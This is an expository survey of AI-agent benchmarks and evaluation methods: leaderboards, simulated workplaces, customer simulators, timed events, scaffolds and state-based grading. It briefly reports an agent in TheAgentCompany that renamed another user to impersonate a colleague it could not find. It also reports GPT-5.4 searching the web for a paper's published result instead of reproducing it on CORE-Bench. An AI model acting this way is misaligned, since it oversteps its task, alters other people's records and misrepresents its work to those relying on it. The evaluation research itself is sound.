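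As of December 5, 2026, the leading entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was Claude Opus 5 at max effort, with batched actions and a limit of 500 steps. It completed 44.33% of tasks, more than double the best completion rate at launch, and earned 77.67% partial credit. However, it is unclear how the completion rate was calculated. A single run of all 108 tasks cannot produce 44.33%, since 47 successes give 43.52% and 48 give 44.44%, so the entry must either leave out some tasks or average several runs. Snorkel AI also lists a second entry with the same model, effort and type of action at 31.43%, and does not explain the 13-point gap. The leaderboard does not include the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

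Changes to the tasks may account for part of that gap. The launch results used the June 24 release, which was revised in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, used the August tasks with further corrections. Averaged over five runs at maximum effort and 500 steps, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks and earned 77.9% partial credit. Claude Opus 5 earned 75.4% partial credit under the same conditions. Steel.dev recorded an earlier Anthropic figure of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic states that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

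OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times. According to Steel.dev, this score is partial credit on a subset of the August tasks that doesn't need the live internet, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better or worse than the Claude models. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed, so the leading entry would appear as 78% on Steel.dev and 44% on Epoch AI. The completion rate is more useful to someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised, because a person still has to find and correct a claim with the wrong amount.

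### Phones and Windows

AndroidWorld, which Google researchers released in 2024, tests agents on an emulated Android phone. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and most are templates in which a program randomly fills in details such as a name, date or amount. A task to record an expense, for example, has a different amount and description in each trial, so an agent gains little from memorising one published answer. The program then creates any data the task needs on the phone and works out the correct result from the same values.

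Random details make some trials harder than others, for example when a name is long or resembles another contact's. Evaluators should therefore give every agent the same random seed. Many variations of one task still test mainly one skill, as with WebArena's templates.

AndroidWorld grades a trial by reading the phone's state through Android's debugging connection. Many apps keep their data in small databases on the device, so the grader can compare, for example, the expense records from before and after the trial instead of interpreting the screen. This requires administrator access to the phone's files and knowledge of how each app stores its data, which favours open-source apps. A commercial banking or shopping app keeps most of its data on the company's servers, where the grader can't read it. As a result, AndroidWorld's grading is reliable, but it tests few of the apps people would most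 like help with. The emulator needs only about 2 GB of memory.

Windows adds a licensing problem. Anyone can download OSWorld's Ubuntu image, but evaluators have to activate Windows before they can use its 43 additional Windows tasks. Windows Agent Arena, a set of about 150 tasks that Microsoft researchers adapted partly from OSWorld, requires users to build their own image from a 90-day trial copy of Windows 11. Laboratories may therefore test on slightly different versions of Windows, so they should record the build number and turn off automatic updates. Windows Agent Arena's office tasks use LibreOffice, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can use Microsoft Office.

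Windows Agent Arena's main contribution was faster evaluation. It divided the tasks among many virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, which cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to about 20 minutes. XLANG Lab followed this example when it moved OSWorld to Amazon's cloud.

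## Simulating workplaces, changing conditions and other agents

In most of the desktop and phone tasks described so far, an agent works alone on a machine that changes only when the agent acts, though there are exceptions such as OSWorld 2.0's mid-task messages. People at work also ask colleagues for information, deal with news that arrives halfway through a job, and compete with others. Evaluators have built all of this into environments, but each addition introduces something a snapshot can't restore, such as another model's wording or the speed of a provider's servers.

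### Applications that share their data

A simulated workplace needs several applications whose records agree. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software startup with four open-source services: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project tracking and RocketChat for messages. In one task, the agent moves unfinished work in Plane to the team's next planning period, notifies the people responsible on RocketChat, measures the test coverage of a GitLab repository, and uploads a report to ownCloud. The task works only if the names in Plane match accounts in RocketChat, so the builders have to fill all the services from one list of employees and reset them together. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the same services because they offer an agent far more possible actions than other benchmarks do.

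A language model plays each colleague, using a profile of that person's role, responsibilities and projects. Some tasks omit facts that only a colleague can supply. For example, to complete a tax form, the agent has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. In another task, an agent couldn't find the right person on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to that person's name.

AppWorld simulates personal life rather than an office. Its nine apps include email, shopping, payments and music, and the agent operates them by writing code. About 100 fictional people have accounts, and their relationships are consistent across the apps. To repay flatmates, an agent might have to identify them in the phone's contacts, find the amount in a note and send the money through the payment app.

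CRMArena-Pro, from Salesforce, runs on the company's customer management software. Language models generated its records, which include accounts, orders and support cases. The generator also gives simulated people hidden traits, such as a support worker's skill, that influence many records at once, so a question about who handles cases badly has a real answer in the data. Like WorkArena, CRMArena-Pro has the drawback of depending on a hosted platform.

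### A policy and a simulated customer

τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, has simpler applications but adds a rulebook and a customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave the agent tools that read and change the database of a shop or an airline, along with a policy document. The tools enforce some of the rules, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the document. The airline's baggage allowance depends on cabin and membership, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

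A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction has to be this detailed so that only one final database is correct, however the conversation goes. The team designed the databases and policies by hand, used GPT-4 to write code that filled the databases, then refined each instruction by watching an agent attempt the task. For the shop, the team ran every task more than 40 times and examined the ones with low success rates.

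Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for the original airline tasks, reports known errors in 24 of the 50, and an agent that does nothing can pass some of them. According to Barres, who works on the benchmark, Sierra included many corrections in τ³-bench, which came out on March 18, 2026. Scores from before and after that date therefore come from different versions of the test.

| Environment | Size | Construction | Recent result |
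|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 4 services, 175 tasks | 20 people, about 3,000 hours | 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenHands 0.28.1 (2025) |
| AppWorld | 9 apps, 750 tasks | hand-built apps; programs create variants of each task | 70.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at high effort, with the best scaffold tested (October 2026) |
| CRMArena-Pro | 25 linked record types, 19 kinds of task | generated records that experts reviewed | about 58% for single requests and 35% for conversations, for leading agents (May 2025) |
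| τ-bench | 115 shop, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks | hand-written policies, generated data | over 80% for leading models (2026) |

The results for TheAgentCompany and CRMArena-Pro come from models that are long out of date, so they are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The AppWorld figure is from Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, a system that runs commercial scaffolds unmodified on several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 52.1% and 61.7% on AppWorld's 585 test tasks, depending on the scaffold.

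The τ-bench figure is from Sierra, which has since added a harder domain in which the agent must find the rules in a large knowledge base. When Sierra released the domain in March 2026, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort passed 25.5% of its tasks on the first try. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was about 40% even when Sierra gave the agent the relevant documents.

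### Mistakes by simulated people

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools too. In its telecom domain, the agent can change the customer's account but can't touch the customer's phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to get the customer to turn airplane mode off. The team also tested agents that controlled everything themselves, without a customer. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower when it had to work through the customer, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Both models are old, but the method is still useful because it separates failures to find a solution from failures to guide somebody through it.

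A simulated customer can also make mistakes that count against the agent. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts:

| Domain | Conversations with a customer error | Conversations with an error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

With that customer, even a perfect agent would score only about 88% on the shop tasks. Leading agents now score above 80%, so small differences between them may come from the customer. The telecom customer is more reliable because fewer of its answers are made up. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, for example, a tool returns the answer from the simulated phone. Xu and colleagues found only one faulty conversation across the 41 tasks that involve simulated coworkers, but they don't describe a turn-by-turn check like this one, so the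 error rates aren't comparable.

A simulator can also follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how simulated customers' behaviour differs from people's on the 165 shop and airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people. A τ-bench score is therefore better for ranking agents that served the same simulated customer than for predicting how many real customers an agent would satisfy.

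Reproducing a score requires the same simulated people. Xu et al. used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate every coworker, and Anthropic withdrew that model a year later. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and, in *MAD-OPD* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 have each played the customer in τ-bench. *MAD-OPD* also leaves out trials that crash, even when the agent caused the crash with malformed tool calls. If 72 of 100 trials succeed and 10 crash, this method gives 72 out of 90, or 80%, instead of 72%. Evaluators should publish the simulator's exact model and prompt, treat a new simulator as a new version of the benchmark, and count crashes that the agent causes as failures.

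### Event schedules and simulated clocks

In τ-bench, nothing happens until the agent or the customer acts. Meta's platform Agents Research Environments, which *ARE* (2025) introduced together with the benchmark Gaia2, lets the environment change on its own. It treats everything that happens as an event, whether the agent sends a message or a friend cancels dinner. The author of a scenario gives each event either a fixed time or a delay after other events. A version of the expense claim might have this schedule:

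```
0 s                      user       "File Tuesday's taxi claim."
claim submitted + 60 s   accounts   email: "Please add cost centre 12."
email + 180 s            deadline   the claim must show cost centre 12
```

The platform also needs a rule for which events to report to the agent. At ARE's default setting, a new email triggers a notification but a new product in the shop doesn't. At the lowest setting, the agent has to check the inbox itself, which makes the same schedule of events harder to handle.

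Simulated time passes while the model generates its response. In the schedule above, a model that takes four minutes to deal with the email misses the deadline even if it changes the claim correctly. When the agent waits, the clock skips ahead to the next event, so a scenario covering several hours can finish in minutes.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used this platform to simulate a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. They generated ten "universes", each holding one invented user's data. The generator creates the contacts first and then writes messages, emails and calendar entries that refer to them. Some inconsistencies remain. For example, a message can mention a photo that doesn't exist. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios in five groups of 160. In one scenario from the Time group, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody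 replies within three minutes.

GPT-5 at high effort scored 0.0% on the Time group, but 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model generated its responses. With the same change, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. When the clock runs, the score also depends on the provider's servers, so heavy load could lower it. Froger and colleagues reduced this problem by pausing the simulation during outages and rate limits. It is best to report both scores, because running the clock tests the whole product, including its servers, while stopping it shows whether the model can plan around a deadline.

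Jung and colleagues reported newer results in October 2026. Their clock runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps over idle periods. These are the scores for Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort:

| Scaffold | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.9% | 92.5% | 37.5% | 73.8% | 28.1% | 62.8% |
| Hermes | 73.8% | 92.5% | 26.9% | 58.8% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
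| Codex | 78.1% | 86.9% | 28.8% | 56.9% | 13.8% | 52.9% |

Adaptability and Time, the two groups in which events arrive during the trial, are by far the hardest. The best average isn't directly comparable to the 42.1% that Froger and colleagues published for GPT-5, because their figure includes two more groups, one with noise and one with other agents. GPT-5 averaged 48.2% over the five groups in the table.

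The rules for ending a trial also differ. The original Gaia2 grades the agent's work when it first sends the user a message, and stops the trial if that work is incomplete. An agent that sends a progress report before finishing therefore fails, even if it would have finished on time. Jung and colleagues let the agent continue and graded the whole trial. The rise from 48.2% to 62.8% thus reflects the combined effects of a newer model, a different scaffold and a more lenient rule for ending trials.

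To check their clock, they ran a parity experiment like Harbor's, running each of 50 scenarios seven times on the original software and on two versions of their own. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time. Results from their system and the original differed about as often as results from two runs on the same system.

### Generating tasks from seeds

A program can also generate whole tasks. It takes a seed (a number that fixes its random choices) and parameters that set properties such as size or difficulty. The same seed, parameters and program version should always produce the same task.

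OpenAI's Procgen (2019), a set of 16 simple video games, used this method to measure memorisation. Researchers trained a program on a limited set of levels and then tested it on new ones. In some games, the program needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did equally well on new levels. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, creates a new dungeon each time it is played. Researchers turned it into a test environment in 2020, and the benchmark BALROG later used it to test language models. A language model may have read guides to NetHack, but it can't have memorised a dungeon created after its training.

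However, new seeds don't prevent a model from learning patterns in the generator's output. If every generated office has the same four kinds of problem, a model trained on thousands of them may do well on similar offices but be unable to handle a fifth kind. Evaluators should hold out some parameter values and combinations as well as seeds. For example, they could develop an agent on tasks with two to five faults and test it on tasks with six to nine.

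The telecom domain of τ²-bench applies the method to customer service. Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of small faults, such as airplane mode being on, and gave each fault functions that create it, repair it and check the repair. A generator combines faults but takes at most one from each group, because faults within a group can conflict. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team chose 114 with a balanced mix of problems and lengths. For every task, a program creates the faults, applies the repairs and confirms that the phone works. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last repair, so an agent can't succeed with a partial solution.

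Some generators create tasks in a way that guarantees a solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of the 15-Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, by changing the number of shuffles. Half of all arrangements of the tiles are impossible to solve, but a generator that starts from the solved board and makes only legal moves always produces a solvable one, since the player can reverse those moves. The number of shuffles is a crude measure of difficulty, because one move can undo another. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, has an exact measure, because the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 63 for six.

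Office and customer-service tasks have no such formula. Barres and colleagues use the number of faults as a rough guide to difficulty, and success fell as that number rose. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o4-mini on mobile-data problems and worse on loss of service. Two sets of tasks that are equally hard for one model can therefore differ in difficulty for another.

To check that a new set is as hard as an old one, evaluators can match the parameters and the lengths of the reference solutions, then run several different agents on both. The sets have to be large. With 100 tasks in each and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. If the aim is only to compare agents, giving every agent the same seeds, as in AndroidWorld, avoids most of this problem. The evaluator should also archive the generated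 tasks, because an update to the generator or its random-number library can make the same seed produce a different task.

### Scoring agents against one another

In an arena, each agent's environment includes other agents. CodeClash, released in 2025, has language models write programs that compete in games such as poker and Robocode, a battle between simulated tanks. In each of 15 rounds, the agents edit their code and then the programs play. TextArena is a collection of text games for one or more players. Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version of a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. Several agents operate machines at the same location, so one agent's price cut takes sales from the others. The agents can also email each other and agree to keep prices high. Each agent's score is the money it has at the end, so a pricing strategy that earns a lot against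 rivals that seldom cut prices can earn little in a price war.

CodeClash ranks models with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model for their results is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time. TextArena uses TrueSkill, a related method that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and can handle games with more than two players. Both methods normally summarise an agent's strength in a single number.

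Suppose three agents play many games, with these win rates:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 45% |

A comes first on average, but A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's than C's, and C's than A's. The ranking also depends on who takes part. If C's developer enters a second copy of C, and the two copies split their games evenly, A's average falls to 50% and B's rises to 57%, so B takes the lead although neither has changed. If C withdraws, A beats B easily.

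Arena operators should therefore publish the win rate for every pair of agents as well as the ratings, and keep some opponents fixed between seasons. Keeping opponents fixed is easier in CodeClash than in the other two, because an evaluator can store the finished programs and run them years later without the models that wrote them. In Vending-Bench Arena, the rivals are live models, so nobody can repeat the contest once a provider has withdrawn one of them.

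### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate raise a similar problem, because an agent may work well with copies of itself and badly with anyone else. DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) tests this in small simulated worlds where players share resources, trade or divide up work. Researchers train their agents in one of these worlds, then test them there with background players that DeepMind trained separately and that the agents have never met. The score is the average reward of the tested agents only. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, and in others a few of them join an established group and have to fit in with its habits.

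Gaia2 includes a version of this test for language models. It replaces the phone's apps with agents, so the main agent has to send them requests instead of using the apps directly. By default, the same model plays every part, but Froger and colleagues also mixed two models from 2025. Llama 4 Maverick scored 8.5% when it played every part, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 29.3%. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%. The main agent's score depends heavily on partners that its developer may not control. An evaluator who expects an agent to work with other companies' agents should test it with several partners, keep some of them out of development, and report each result separately, because an average can hide a partner that the agent almost always fails with.

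## Choosing what the agent sees and can do

Every evaluator has to decide how the agent perceives and acts on its environment. In the expense task, the agent could look at screenshots and click, or it could call a function such as `create_claim(date, amount, category, receipt)`, which replaces perhaps ten steps with one. The function also makes the task easier because its definition lists the category as required, so the agent never gets the error it got on the website.

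### What each format costs and rules out

The model receives every observation as tokens. The sizes below are order-of-magnitude estimates because they depend on the model, the screen resolution and the page.

| What the agent sees | Tokens per observation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | one to a few thousand | anything off the screen, and sometimes small text |
| Accessibility tree | a thousand to tens of thousands | images, charts, colours and unlabelled buttons |
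| Page source | often tens of thousands or more | how the page looks |
| Terminal text | from almost none to more than the model can read | anything graphical |
| Structured tool output | usually tens to hundreds | whatever the tool's author left out |

Scaffolds usually resend earlier observations with each new one. For 50 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each, this adds up to about 1.9 million input tokens, compared with 360,000 if the scaffold keeps only the latest five. But providers give a large discount on input that repeats the start of an earlier request, and dropping old screenshots changes that start. At the prices *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping everything would cost about $1.10, while keeping five screenshots would cost about $1.40 and leave the agent with less information.

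Clicks and key presses work in any program a person can use, but they are slow, and the agent can miss its target. A shell command can rename a thousand files at once but can't operate a program that has only a graphical interface. Code adds loops and conditions, though an error partway through can leave the work unfinished. API calls are precise, but they cover only the operations that the application's developers chose to offer. Batching, in which the model requests several actions in one response, saves model calls. But the agent then acts without seeing the intermediate results, so if the first click opens a dialog, the second may land on it.

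If the agent has several of these options, the evaluator may measure a different skill from the intended one, as with the OSWorld tasks that an agent can solve through a terminal. *CUA-SWE* (2026) deliberately combines coding and computer use within one software task and checks the resulting program with deterministic tests.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machines to use directly, and treats special interfaces that let agents use human software as a transitional solution. Until developers do so, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can use an old reimbursement website has to test the agent on that website.

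### SWE-agent and the return to a plain shell

In 2024, a better interface could make a large difference. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for working on code. A file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. A search command listed up to 50 matches and asked for a narrower query if there were more. The scaffold also shortened all but the last five observations to one line each. The team then changed one part at a time and ran the agent on 300 SWE-bench tasks, with a budget of $4 per task:

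| Interface | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
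| Plain shell, without one | 7.3% |

One percentage point is only three tasks, so the smallest drops could be due to chance. The larger drops have plausible explanations. Without the edit command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use awkward text-replacement commands, and got no feedback on the result. Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context.

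Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent scores 10.7 points higher than the plain shell, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example. The gain is 7 points when both have the example and 9 when neither does.

In 2025, the SWE-agent team built mini-SWE-agent to see how simple a coding agent could be and still do well. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the bash shell. Every command runs in a new process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. The agent simply adds each step to the history. With Claude Sonnet 4, it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 70% that Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished scaffold. The project page later reported 74% with Gemini 3 Pro.

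The developers say this is because companies trained earlier models mainly to chat but now train models to work as coding agents. A model that has learned to navigate a repository needs less help from its tools. This is plausible, but the results don't isolate the cause because both the models and the tasks changed between the two projects. A shell is also unusually well suited to repairing code. Someone building a new coding evaluation could still reasonably start with bash and add a tool only if it raises the score on development tasks.

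METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no benefit from more elaborate scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither commercial scaffold gave agents a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolds. One of METR's scaffolds is just a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

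### How much scaffolds still matter

Harness-Bench tests this on a wider range of work. It compares seven scaffolds, which it calls "harnesses": Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Yao and colleagues ran each with ten models on 274 general office and software tasks, and with seven models on 26 tasks that involve images or other media. Programs check three to seven parts of each result and give partial credit, but a prohibited action reduces the score to zero. Every agent had at most 150 turns.

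On the general tasks, nine of the ten models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher with their best scaffold than with their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 with Goose to 65.1 with OpenCode. One reason was that Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, whereas other models read the files through Goose's shell. But these calls occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap.

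No scaffold was best for every model, and models did not consistently do better with their own developer's scaffold. On the general tasks, none of the three OpenAI models scored highest with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 69.8 with Codex and 73.1 with OpenClaw. On the 26 multimedia tasks, however, two of the three models scored highest with Codex.

Each combination ran only once per task, so small gaps are unreliable. The share of tasks on which GLM-5.3 earned full credit ranged from 22.3% with Codex to 35.8% with OpenCode. If seven scaffolds were equally good and their results independent, chance alone would typically separate the best from the worst by about 7 points. GLM-5.3's gap of 13.5 points is well above that, but GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 9.1 points is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Yao and colleagues also chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks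 and tested the choice on others. This raised the full-credit rate by about 2.6 points compared with using one scaffold for all models, and left the average score almost unchanged. Most of the benefit of choosing a scaffold comes from avoiding a bad combination.

UniACE, the framework mentioned earlier for its stored web pages, keeps the scaffold the same and moves it between benchmarks. Zhu, Li and colleagues ran 15 models on seven benchmarks and compared some of the results with the published scores:

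| Benchmark and model | Published | Shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench database, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench shop, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench shop, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench shop, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench telecom, GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

The shared scaffold thus reversed the order of two models on τ-bench, though all of these models are old. The AgentBench result has the clearest cause: the original scaffold extracted actions from the model's text, while UniACE uses structured tool calls, which avoid many of the format errors described earlier. The other changes are harder to attribute because prompts, control loops and step limits may all have changed together. UniACE states a maximum of 20 steps per agent but reports an average of 34.6 steps for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the telecom tasks, so it is unclear how the limit worked.

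### The CORE-Bench case

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run at Princeton University, was designed to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. On live websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which relies on screenshots. One Browser-Use run cost nine times as much as a SeeAct run, but the two runs used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observation format on cost.

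CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce particular results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, HAL's scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that the same model did far better with Claude Code. The team confirmed a score of 78% and announced it in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. After checking the failures by hand, the team accepted answers to eight tasks that the grader had rejected. Some of these answers differed from the reference only by rounding errors. The team also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

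The team was unsure why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones. The 95% isn't comparable with the original 42%, because the hand-checking covered only Claude Code's answers.

In June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, published a repaired version with 39 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1. Its results complicate the story:

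| Benchmark | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51% | 95% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to 8, a difference of three tasks. However, the tasks had changed, and in the new comparison the model ran with extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst result on v1.1, depending on the model. The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance.

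Part of that gap comes from how the agent obtained its answers. GPT-5.4 read the answer from an image of a figure in 56% of trials with CORE-Agent, but in only 1% with Codex, where it mostly used the program's text output. Reading a figure succeeded 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned that code. In one CORE-Agent trial, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted the wrong number. Claude Opus 4.6 found a similar fault in the same task and repaired the links. A faulty scaffold can therefore lower one model's score much more than another's.

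### A common scaffold or each developer's own

Evaluators who want to compare models can use one scaffold for all of them. SWE-bench's "bash only" ranking runs every model with mini-SWE-agent, as does the whole leaderboard of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. This approach takes little work, is easy for others to repeat, and keeps developers from gaining an advantage through better products built around their models. The results support the claim that model A did better than model B with this scaffold and these settings, but they don't show that A is better in general, because a common scaffold can still suit one model more than another. GPT-5.4, for example, would look like a poor model if judged only by its CORE-Agent score.

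The alternative is to let each developer supply its best scaffold. The result then describes something a customer can use, and improvements in memory or tools count as progress. It supports the claim that one complete agent did better than another under the same external rules, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the model. Outsiders also can't repeat the test if the scaffold is private. Developers may try many scaffolds and report the highest score, which will partly reflect luck unless they choose the scaffold using separate tasks.

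Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend separate rankings for the two kinds of result. They also warn against using one company's product as the common scaffold, since its design may depend on that company's models. A buyer should generally rely on tests of complete agents, while a researcher studying progress in models should prefer a common scaffold. In tests for dangerous abilities, a weak scaffold is the greater risk because it can make a model look safer than it is, so the evaluator should try several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and report the strongest result and the number tried.

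### Settings to report

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also propose a minimum list of things to report. A fuller list, which takes in the problems above, would include:

- **The claim.** State whether the score is for a model or a complete agent, and which parts were the same for every entrant.
- **The model.** Give the exact version, reasoning effort, temperature and provider. For open-weight models, name the software that ran them, because the same weights can produce different outputs in different programs.
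- **The scaffold.** Give its version, prompts, worked examples and any changes from the default settings, including whether it could start further agents.
- **Observations.** Give the format, the screen resolution and the point at which the scaffold cuts off long output.
- **Actions.** List the tools with their definitions. State whether the model could batch actions, whether it used structured calls or plain text, and what happened after an invalid call. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, partly because version 2 switched from text to structured calls.
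- **Memory.** Give the maximum context length and explain what the scaffold removes or summarises. In 38 of 237 Nanobot trials that Yao and colleagues inspected, the scaffold replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them.
- **Limits.** Give the limits on steps, time and money, and define a step. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, for instance, defaults to 250 steps per task and 60 seconds per command.
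- **Tasks and grading.** Give the versions of the task set, environment and grader, and list every task that the evaluator left out or graded by hand.
- **Trials.** Give the number per task, the uncertainty of the score, and the treatment of crashes, retries and requests that a provider's content filter blocked.

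## Grading the result, the path and the harm done

Outcome-based grading lets the agent choose its method, but it catches only what the grader checks. Some rules also apply to the agent's steps, and checking those may require trajectory-based grading.

### Checking the final state

Graders check final states in four main ways. They can run what the agent built and test its behaviour, as SWE-bench does with repaired code. They can compare the agent's file with a reference copy, usually by extracting the values first, because a comparison of raw bytes would fail a correct spreadsheet that was saved at a different time. They can query a database for particular records, such as all claims dated Tuesday, but this misses anything nobody thought to query. Or they can compare the whole state before and after the trial, which also catches unforeseen changes but flags harmless ones too, such as a log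 entry or an email marked as read.

The author of a whole-state comparison therefore has to decide which changes the task requires and which it merely permits. If D is the set of differences between the starting and final states, R the required changes and A the permitted ones, a trial passes when

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A.

In words, every required change happened, and every change that happened was either required or permitted.

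In the expense task, the agent has to bring about five conditions:

1. The database contains exactly one new claim.
2. Its amount is €42.50.
3. Its date is Tuesday's.
4. Its category is "travel".
5. Its attachment is Tuesday's receipt.

It also has to leave three things alone:

6. The three old claims are the same as before.
7. The mailbox holds the same messages as before.
8. Nothing else in the expenses database has changed, apart from log entries.

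Suppose four agents attempt the task. The first does everything correctly. The second submits the claim without the receipt. The third opens an old claim for €18.00 to see how the form works, accidentally saves the new amount over the old one, and then files Tuesday's claim correctly. The fourth does nothing.

Let cᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the condition's weight. The two usual scores for m conditions are:

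```
all or nothing         S = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ
weighted checkpoints   P = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)
```

The four trials then score as follows:

| Scoring rule | Correct | No receipt | Old claim altered | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, conditions 1–5 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All or nothing, all eight conditions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
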